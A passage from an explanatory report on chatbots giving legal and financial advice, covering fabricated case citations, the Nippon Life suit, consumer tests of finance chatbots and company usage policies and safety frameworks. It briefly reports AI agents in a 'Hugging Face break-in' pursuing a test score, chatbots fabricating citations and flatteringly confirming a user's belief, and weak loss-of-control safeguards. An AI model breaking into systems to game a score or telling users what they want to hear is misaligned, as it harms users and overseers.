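Other invented citations appear to be altered versions of real ones. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which appears in volume 516 of that court's reports. ChatGPT kept the name and volume number but gave a different series of reports, a lower court and a date twelve years later. It also kept the volume number of a real bankruptcy case, *In re BDC 56*, but changed the series. These errors are consistent with a program that has learned to associate a name with a number but doesn't reliably retain the rest of the record.

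### More than 2,000 cases

Similar cases came shortly before *Mata*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI fabrications, lists an April 2023 decision in which a court fined a Brazilian lawyer for a filing that contained a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In May 2023, an Australian appeal court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious rulings. But *Mata* was the first case to become widely known, and the programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. In a post about Charlotin's database, also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

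eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded the first two totals below. The last comes from Vaquill, a legal technology company.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

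The database was still growing quickly in October 2026, but its growth was no longer accelerating. The pace is at best a rough guide, because it depends on both the number of decisions and when Charlotin learns of them.

Some of the growth may come from courts and lawyers getting better at spotting fabrications. eDiscovery Today doubted this because people had not also found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But lawyers have little reason to reread the papers in a closed case, so better detection could still explain part of the rise.

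About two thirds of the 2,184 cases are American, and the cases involve people without lawyers as well as professionals. Of five entries from April to June 2023, three concern people who represented themselves. One of them, in Maine, received a harsher penalty than the lawyers in *Mata*. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees. Self-represented litigants seem to be using AI more every year. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of these litigants' filings, but a flag doesn't show that anything in a filing was false.

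In June 2025, the High Court in England considered two cases in which lawyers had cited rulings that do not exist. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five. In the other case, 18 of 45 citations were to non-existent rulings, and the solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned the whole profession that other lawyers could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

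None of these totals gives an error rate. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The totals omit fabrications that nobody noticed and bad advice that never reached a court, such as a wrong answer about how much notice a landlord must give. It is also unknown how many filings people prepared with AI and got right.

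### Research tools that look up real cases

Legal publishers sell tools that search a collection of real judgments and pass the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented cases less likely because the model can copy a citation from the extract instead of composing one.

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading tools of this kind on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support its claims. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. These were lower than GPT-4's rate on the same questions, but high for products sold to lawyers.

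A tool could fail this test without inventing anything. The fake *Varghese* opinion contains an error of this kind. It cites *In re Rimstat*, a real decision with a correct citation, as an authority on bankruptcy, when *Rimstat* is about punishing lawyers for misconduct. A tool that searches real documents can still make such errors. The search may return a ruling that uses the right words about a different legal question, or one that a later court has overturned. When the model summarises what it finds, it may also present the losing side's argument as the court's decision. These errors are harder to catch than a fake case, because a lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss them.

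Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and the products have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem remains. In 2026, UNC Law Library described such tools as prone to hallucinate. It pointed to *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court ruling from that year, though one ruling is not enough to establish how common the errors are today.

People also make mistakes without AI, so even a fairly high error rate would not settle whether lawyers should use it. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students considerably more productive on most tasks. The work done with o1-preview contained some fabrications, while students using Vincent AI produced about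 as many as students working without AI. The trial used students and set exercises, so it is weaker evidence about practising lawyers with deadlines and clients. But it suggests that retrieval can give a trained person most of the benefit without adding many fabrications.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

People who rely on a chatbot instead of a lawyer have no trained person to check the draft. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI over what one such person filed. The following account is the insurer's, and no court has tested its claims about what ChatGPT did.

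In 2021, Nippon Life stopped paying Graciela Dela Torre benefits under her employer's disability cover. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up all further claims. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, in which she argued, among other things, that they had pressed her to sign a blank signature page.

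The court refused in February 2025, saying that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then Dela Torre had started a second suit against other companies, and she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar requests in that case alone. One filing cited a 2013 ruling, *Carr v. Gateway*, but the place it gave in the law reports contains only unrelated employment cases. When somebody later asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it gave the same volume, page and year.

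Nippon Life says all this cost it about $300,000. It wants that sum back, plus $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois. It claims that OpenAI practised law without a licence, induced Dela Torre to break her settlement and helped her to abuse the court process.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in May. It argued that ChatGPT is not a "person" but a tool that predicts suitable sequences of words, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). It also argued that the insurer's frustration at having to defend a lawsuit was no basis for holding OpenAI liable, RTÉ reported. The suit was still pending in October 2026.

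Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers but calls it a word predictor that cannot give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because software can be very useful without intending anything, as tax software is. Nippon Life has a better reply. It is suing the company, not the chatbot, and a company can be responsible for what its tool does.

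The claim about unlicensed practice depends on what counts as practising law. Illinois courts have defined it broadly enough to include preparing court papers and giving legal advice. But South Carolina's highest court decided in 2014 that the website LegalZoom was not practising law when it helped customers fill in legal forms, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Drafting an argument from a customer's own story goes well beyond filling in a form. Kalish writes that the case would be clear-cut if a friend without a licence had done the same for Dela Torre. He also notes that a 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations to provide legal services, which would seem to fit OpenAI well. Nippon Life relied instead on an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

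Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* considers the other two claims more promising, because a court could accept them without deciding whether an AI can practise law. It says they require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced baseless filings that harmed someone. But according to Nippon Life's own complaint, the claim about the settlement requires that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. The insurer says OpenAI knew because Dela Torre described the settlement to ChatGPT and because the company monitors chats. However, automated screening for abuse does not mean that anyone at OpenAI knew about her settlement.

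Nippon Life has also argued that ChatGPT can act with intent, citing OpenAI's description of its agents in the Hugging Face break-in as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Those agents were using tools over many hours to pursue a test score, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a chatbot answering a policyholder's questions.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble ChatGPT caused. Dela Torre wanted to reopen her case before she consulted it, and she might have filed a motion anyway. The insurer's strongest argument is that a woman with no legal training and injured hands could not have kept up so many filings alone. If so, ChatGPT's main contribution was to let her produce each new motion with little effort or expense, while Nippon Life still had to pay lawyers to answer it.

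### People who cannot afford a lawyer

The best argument for letting chatbots give legal advice is that many users would otherwise have none. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom said that licensing exists to protect clients from bad legal services, but that it can also keep people from getting help and prop up lawyers' earnings. He noted that people without lawyers often face institutions such as banks. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches AI policy, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's rule against tailored legal advice would mainly hurt people representing themselves, who would keep using ChatGPT for such advice anyway.

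This argument is persuasive for somebody who would otherwise ignore a court summons and lose by default. It is much weaker in Dela Torre's case, because she had a lawyer who gave her correct advice five weeks before the court confirmed it.

Neither the number of people who use chatbots for legal help nor the quality of their filings shows whether they benefit. Suppose a bank sues 1,000 people over unpaid debts. Without chatbots, 300 people respond, and 40% of them, or 120 people, get the claim reduced or dropped. With chatbots, 500 respond, but their filings are weaker and only 30%, or 150 people, succeed. The average filing is worse, but 30 more people are better off. However, 350 people now do the work of responding and still lose, up from 180, and the bank and the court have 200 more responses to handle.

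These figures are invented. A randomised trial could supply real ones by measuring what people achieve with a chatbot, as the Oxford health trial did. Researchers could offer a chatbot to some people facing eviction or debt claims and give the rest the court's usual self-help material. They would follow both groups until their cases ended and record who met the deadlines, who kept their home or money, and who had to pay the other side's costs.

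The researchers would also have to follow people who never filed anything. Sometimes the most valuable legal advice is that there is no case, and a study based only on court records would miss everyone who took a chatbot's correct advice not to sue.

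## Financial advice from chatbots

A mistake in a chatbot's financial advice can go unnoticed for much longer than an invented case in a legal filing. Opposing lawyers usually point out the invented case within weeks, but a saver who puts her pension into the wrong fund has no opponent checking her choice and may not notice the mistake for twenty years.

### When information becomes advice

Anyone in Britain may explain how investments work, for example by saying that index funds usually charge less than managed ones. But firms need authorisation to recommend investments based on a person's circumstances, such as telling someone who retires in two years and owes £20,000 to sell their share fund and buy a particular bond fund. TechRadar's *The AI advice gap* explains that the rules depend on what a firm does, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm does it.

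PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) describes the adviser-client relationship these rules assume. A licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims for bad advice. A British client can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation.

A chatbot can give recommendations as easily as information, but the user gets none of this protection. The Ombudsman's spokeswoman said that people who rely on AI-generated advice cannot bring a complaint, according to LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. A saver's rights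 could therefore depend on which product she used, even if both products were built on the same model and gave the same answer.

In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated and 32% expected compensation if it went wrong.

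### A planted error about tax-free savings

In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to consult a professional when necessary.

One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake. An ISA is an account that shelters savings or investments from tax, and the yearly limit was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000.

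The table adds the scores from a second test in 2026, in which Which? asked five free tools 15 questions about personal finance.

| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Corrected the false limit | Overall score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | Yes | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | Not reported | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | Yes | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | No | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | No | 60% |
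| Meta AI | 55% | Yes | Not tested |

Meta AI had the lowest overall score in 2025 but caught the mistake, so a tool's overall score is a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular error. The failure to catch it resembles the one in *Mata*, where ChatGPT also accepted a false assumption.

Suppose a saver believes the false limit and pays £25,000 into ISAs. The extra £5,000 does not qualify for the tax exemption. At 4% interest, it would earn £200 in a year, on which she could owe £40 in tax at the basic rate or £80 at the higher rate. Most people would owe nothing, because basic-rate taxpayers can usually earn £1,000 of interest tax-free outside an ISA. Her problem would mainly be sorting out the excess payment with the tax office.

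She might lose more by not hearing about other places to put the surplus £5,000, which Perplexity and Meta AI did suggest. If she had put it into a pension, basic-rate tax relief would normally have added £1,250, but she could not have spent the money for years.

Outdated limits can matter more when they concern the safety of savings. In another check, Which? found ChatGPT saying that the state-backed compensation scheme covers up to £85,000 if a bank fails, after the limit had risen to £120,000. This error was fairly harmless, since it might only lead a saver with £100,000 to split it needlessly between two banks. If the limit had fallen from £120,000 to £85,000, an outdated answer could have left £15,000 of her money unprotected.

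In the 2026 test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. The tools did better on simple questions, such as how much the state pension pays.

The researchers gave each answer a mark out of 20, so the accuracy marks, which ranged from 58% to 67%, don't mean that a third or more of the answers were wrong. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search switched on. Google's objection is a good reason to ignore small differences between the tools, but an outdated tax rate is an error however many questions were asked.

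### A thousand invented clients

The Which? tests mainly checked facts. A recommendation can contain no false statement and still be wrong for the person who receives it.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the profiles of 1,000 invented clients. The profiles covered clients' age, income, savings, debt and dependants, how soon they would need the money, and how much risk they said they could tolerate. The models divided each client's money among 20 products, including savings accounts, share funds and cryptocurrency.

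Ross and Lo examined which facts about the client affected the portfolios, rather than marking the portfolios right or wrong, because advisers reasonably disagree about the best portfolio. For each type of investment, they fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocation from the client's profile, and calculated the share of the prediction that came from each characteristic. They then added up the squares of these shares to get a concentration score, which is 0.1 if ten characteristics matter equally and 1 if only one matters.

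Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the prediction of GPT-4o's allocation to shares, which alone adds 0.88², or about 0.77, to the score. It accounted for only 55% for GPT-5.4, so the newer model's allocation depended more on the rest of the profile.

Financial advisers are supposed to consider how much a client can afford to lose as well as how much risk the client is willing to take. A 30-year-old and a 62-year-old might both call themselves aggressive investors. The younger one has decades to recover from a crash, but the older one may need the money in three years. A model that relies mostly on their stated attitude would give them portfolios that are too similar.

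The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Ross and Lo acknowledge that other researchers consider it broadly appropriate to follow clients' stated risk tolerance. They did not give the same profiles to human advisers, who may also rely heavily on stated risk tolerance. They also varied the clients' characteristics independently, which helped to separate each one's effect but produced some unusual client profiles.

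### Too cautious or too concentrated?

The portfolios in Ross and Lo's study were moderately diversified, roughly as if the models had split the money equally among five or six products. But the options were mostly broad funds and savings products, so no model could invest heavily in one company.

*AI managed household portfolios*, a preliminary study, found much more concentrated portfolios. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that a version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, mostly large technology companies, and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. If Nvidia's shares halved, the saver would lose 9% to 10% of her portfolio from that holding alone. The recommendations followed media attention. They could beat the market, but they earned no extra return after the researchers adjusted for risk.

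In another study with similar findings, described by the University of St. Gallen, the models favoured technology companies, consumer companies and shares that had recently been heavily traded. They also chose portfolios with higher fees than the benchmark. Telling a model that the saver did not want to pay management fees had limited effect.

Researchers at King's Business School found the opposite fault, with most of the models they tested recommending more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, for little reduction in long-term volatility. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), someone who invested £100,000 on a chatbot's advice could have as much as £42,000 less after 20 years than with an adviser. What appears to be an earlier draft, by Baeckstrom and Matkovskyy, put the final wealth from the models'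 portfolios about 1% to 7% below that from the advisers'. The two figures are closer than they look, because £42,000 is the worst case and would be about 10% of the final sum if £100,000 would have grown to £400,000 with an adviser.

A model can make both mistakes at once, by putting too little money into shares and choosing shares in too few companies. The advice may also depend on which chatbot the saver uses. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor: Same Client, Different Advice* (2026), a preprint, gave 1,000 profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

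### What simulated savers leave out

Unlike invented clients, real savers forget to mention debts, overestimate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising, and sell when prices fall. A portfolio that earns less in a simulation could therefore leave a nervous saver richer if it keeps her from selling everything during a crash.

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the lifetimes that would result. This method accounts for how people phrase their questions, but it assumes that they follow the advice. The Oxford health trial showed that much can go wrong between a model's answer and a person's decision.

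### Slow losses, shared models and sponsored links

Suppose someone invests £10,000 for 30 years in a fund that returns 6% a year before fees. Without fees, she ends up with about £57,400. If a fee reduces her return to 5%, she ends up with about £43,200. The difference after the first year is only £100, so she has little reason to notice it.

Luck can also hide bad advice, since a dangerously concentrated portfolio will look clever if Nvidia keeps rising. This arithmetic is solid, and the St Gallen findings suggest that some models do recommend more expensive funds. But ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can have measured 30-year results for savers who relied on it.

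Savers can also affect one another. If millions of people buy the same share on a chatbot's advice, they push up its price, and they may all try to sell at once. In July 2026, *The Mills Review*, an inquiry commissioned by the FCA's board, warned that reliance on similar models could lead to herding (Mills, 2026). It also suggested that the effects of a change to one widely used model could spread quickly through markets.

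There is some evidence that chatbots recommend similar investments, because several models favoured the same technology shares. Ross and Lo also found that requiring a web search made the newer models' portfolios more alike across clients, even though it spread each client's money more widely. However, these studies examined recommendations rather than trades, and none showed that chatbot users had moved a market. The worry is that a new version of a model might tell all its users to sell in the same week, though disagreement between models would reduce the risk. Similar holdings are not dangerous in themselves, since index funds already lead millions of people to own the same shares.

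Commercial influence is easier to document. When Which? asked about tax refunds in 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the government's free service and companies that charge high fees. In the 2026 test, Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a sponsored link to a firm that buys houses for cash, often below market price.

These cases show that paid or costly services can reach users through chatbots, but not that a developer has changed its model's investment recommendations for money. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that older models clearly favoured some products, but a model could learn such a preference from its training text. Paid recommendations are still a credible risk, because whoever controls the chatbot can influence which products people see first. Human advisers have faced the same temptation when fund companies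 paid them commission.

### ChatGPT with a view of the bank account

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some American customers connect ChatGPT to their bank, credit card and investment accounts. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or move money. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 200 million people a month already asked ChatGPT about money.

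Access to accounts could prevent some of the misunderstandings in the Oxford trial, where people left out facts that the chatbot needed. But Ross and Lo's models had full profiles and still gave most of the details little weight. OpenAI's default model for the service scored 79 out of 100 on a test that the company developed with finance professionals. That is encouraging, but the test is the company's own, and the score does not measure how costly the remaining mistakes would be.

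OpenAI also plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, through the software company Intuit. This would be convenient, but it might give OpenAI an interest in the sale. OpenAI states that the service does not replace professional advice. The Next Web points out that ChatGPT, unlike a human adviser, has no legal duty to act in the client's best interest.

### The FCA's response

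Mills recommended that, within three to six months, the FCA review how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, according to Deloitte. On 19 October, the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA is incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work. Jessica Rusu, an FCA board member, said the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

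Clearer warnings may not achieve much. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already say that their tools do not replace professionals or advise users to consult one, yet almost half of the young investors in the FCA's survey thought the information was regulated. The regulatory boundary would be harder to apply to ChatGPT's finance service if OpenAI brought it to Britain, because the service was built for managing money but runs inside a general-purpose chatbot.

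The FCA is also responding to fraudsters who use AI. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that use AI in some credit and insurance decisions.

### The 91% without an adviser

Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Moving all of it to accounts paying two percentage points more would earn savers an extra £6 billion a year. For many savers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is doing nothing. Wachter made a similar argument about patients who cannot see a doctor. The King's researchers found that human advisers' fees erased much of their advantage over the models.

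Three studies in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) found that chatbots designed to correct harmful misconceptions about money could do so durably. When the researchers only told the model to discuss a misconception, the conversation worked no better than letting people reflect alone, and undirected conversations could even strengthen the false belief. An ordinary chatbot without such a design may therefore not help.

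The alternatives to chatbots are also improving. New FCA rules allow banks to offer free guidance on pensions and investments from April 2026, according to City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice*. Someone who relies on a chatbot instead of this service may end up worse off, even if the chatbot's answer is better than no guidance.

The case for chatbots is strongest when the user can check the answer and undo the decision. A saver with £10,000 in an account paying 1% can earn £300 more a year by moving it to one paying 4%, and can confirm the rate on the bank's website first. Giving up a guaranteed workplace pension is much harder to judge and usually irreversible. British law requires people to take regulated advice before they transfer such a pension if it is worth more than £30,000.

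## How company policies and laws divide responsibility

The British pension rule covers one risky transaction, regardless of what persuaded the saver to make it. Most rules that apply to language models are also narrow, and existential risk, malicious use and high-stakes advice each fall mainly under different rules.

| Concern | Main rules | Whom they bind | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
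| Loss of control | Safety frameworks, backed by law in the EU and California | Developers of the most capable models | Fines in those places, bad publicity elsewhere |
| Malicious use | Usage policies and criminal law | The user | A closed account or prosecution |
| High-stakes advice | Licensing, product and liability law | The professional or business providing the advice | Compensation, a fine or a lost licence |

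A developer's safety framework is its published plan for handling catastrophic risks from its own models, while its usage policy lists rules for its customers.

### OpenAI's rules since 2021

At first, OpenAI checked products built on its models before they reached the public. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that in 2021 the company set detailed requirements case by case and ruled out tools that generated tweets. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for approval. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead.

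In early 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) banned tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. The health rule had no such exception and prohibited telling people that they had, or did not have, a certain condition. Taken literally, it would have ruled out many ordinary conversations with ChatGPT about a rash. Companies selling medical, financial or legal products to consumers also had to display a disclaimer about the AI's limitations.

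In October 2025, OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products. These *Usage policies* (2025) barred "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request and that OpenAI said its behaviour had not changed.

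The wording left it unclear who was providing the advice. When the woman with the sore knee asks about ibuprofen, ChatGPT gives the advice, but she is the one who agreed to the policy, so she could have broken the rule just by asking. The lawyer Oliver Roberts told Bloomberg Government that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could countersue the user for violating its terms.

### What changed in November 2026

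The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 bars customers from "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a licensed professional. The woman isn't building or offering anything, so she can ask about her own illness without breaking this rule. A countersuit against her would now be much harder to justify. But the new wording does not make the answer more accurate or give her a new right to compensation if it is wrong.

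The rule clearly applies to a company that sells a legal assistant, such as a start-up whose app uses an OpenAI model to read a tenant's eviction notice and tell her how to respond. A lawyer must have "appropriate involvement", which OpenAI does not define. If that means reading every answer, the app may cost almost as much as a lawyer. If it only means designing the questions and checking a sample of answers, most tenants will get advice that nobody has reviewed. This is less of a problem for a tool sold to law firms, because its users are licensed themselves.

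The start-up also can't call its app an "AI attorney", because the new version bars customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

None of this restricts OpenAI's own chatbot. The tenant could paste her eviction notice into ChatGPT and get much the same advice with no lawyer involved. People may trust a product sold as a legal assistant more than a general chatbot, which is one argument for treating the two differently. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT Health and the personal finance service, which OpenAI built for people with questions about their own health and money.

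OpenAI also changed its rule on automation. The 2025 version barred automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review in areas such as housing, credit, law and medicine. The new version replaces "decisions" with "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) describes this as a clarification, but the new wording is better suited to agents. The word "decisions" covers a program that rejects rental applications, but it might not cover an agent that sends a tenant's defence to the court on her instructions, even though she could lose her home if the agent makes a mistake.

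Any human, qualified or not, can do the review. Graciela Dela Torre, whose filings led Nippon Life to sue OpenAI, could have met this requirement by reading each motion before she filed it.

### Anthropic's qualified reviewer

Under Anthropic's stricter *Usage Policy*, a qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer also remains responsible for its accuracy. The recipient must be told that AI helped produce the advice. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the effective date as 12 November 2026.

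The requirements cover eleven areas, including interpreting a person's symptoms, preparing someone's court papers, recommending particular investments, and making decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. They don't cover general information or help with understanding a doctor's diagnosis. An insurer can pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any decision to refuse the claim or pay only part of it. This is sensible, because a mistaken refusal could leave a patient without treatment, which is worse than the insurer losing money on a mistaken payment.

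Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the earlier requirements to output that consumers see. The newer requirements apply whenever the advice or decision concerns an individual, so they also cover an insurer's internal claims tool.

The table compares how the two companies' rules would probably apply to four invented cases.

| Case | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
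|---|---|---|---|
| A woman asks about her own painkiller | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A start-up sells tenants tailored legal advice | Needs a licensed professional | Needs a licensed professional | A qualified person must review the advice; tenants must know AI was used |
| A law firm uses a model for internal research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company's agent files customers' court papers unchecked | Barred if filing counts as a decision | Barred | Barred |

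Anthropic's rules address the woman's question about the painkiller less explicitly than OpenAI's do. Claude's answer could count as a high-risk recommendation that no qualified person has reviewed. But Anthropic offers Claude to the public, and its review requirement refers to delivering advice to an individual, so the company presumably does not mean to forbid her question.

### Rules against malicious users

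Both companies ban fraud, spam, harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery, but they differ on politics. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying altogether. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Users had complained that the ban hindered policy research and civic education. A candidate who gets help with an honest leaflet would therefore seem to break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

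Anthropic now also prohibits planting material that disguises its origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use. A company can enforce such rules only against people who use its services. It can warn them, limit their access or close their accounts, as Anthropic did with the operators of the Malaysian election platform. Criminal law also applies to a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, but the police have to identify him first, and he may live in another country. In the Grok case, the newer laws on intimate imagery also imposed duties on the platform and the maker of the tool.

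### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities to test for, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Most companies track two to four areas, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks therefore also cover the most extreme kinds of malicious use.

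OpenAI also used to track persuasion as a risk. It removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and now addresses it through other measures, including its usage policy.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best practice found on each criterion would have scored 54%, so even the leaders lacked commitments that their competitors had made.

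Measures against loss of control were especially weak, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. They also gave themselves a lot of discretion; xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a dangerous system. Anthropic's framework allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had already developed an equally dangerous model without the stronger ones, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, they could all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful company.

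The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly, while one with a detailed document could score well without following it. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

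The two leaders have since changed their approach. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its own, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The company also says it believes frontier models should train without live internet access, a much more specific safeguard than most of those in the 2025 frameworks.

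### Why wrong medical advice falls outside

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A fatal answer about a painkiller is plausible, and the death is irremediable. But a single death is not severe under OpenAI's definition, which Stelling and colleagues quote as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Bad medical advice is also not net new, since people already get it from websites and relatives.

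OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, close to the one in California's law. Bad advice would rarely meet even this threshold, because it usually harms people one at a time. If ChatGPT's health answers seriously harmed 40 people a day, they would harm 14,600 people in a year, but no single incident would have more than 50 victims. A faulty update that made a chatbot recommend the same dangerous dose to thousands of people might be an exception, if a regulator treated the update as one incident.

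Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, criticises this focus on catastrophes. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always paid too little attention to harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Separate rules for containing agents and for high-stakes advice make sense, because a plan for containing agents would not improve an answer about ibuprofen. The usage policies specify when customers should involve a professional, but neither company's policy sets an error rate above which the company would withhold its own chatbot.

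### The EU AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act regulates some systems according to their purpose and some models according to their capability.

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and scoring them on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk uses are legal but carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

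Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance, and it requires developers to assess four risks:

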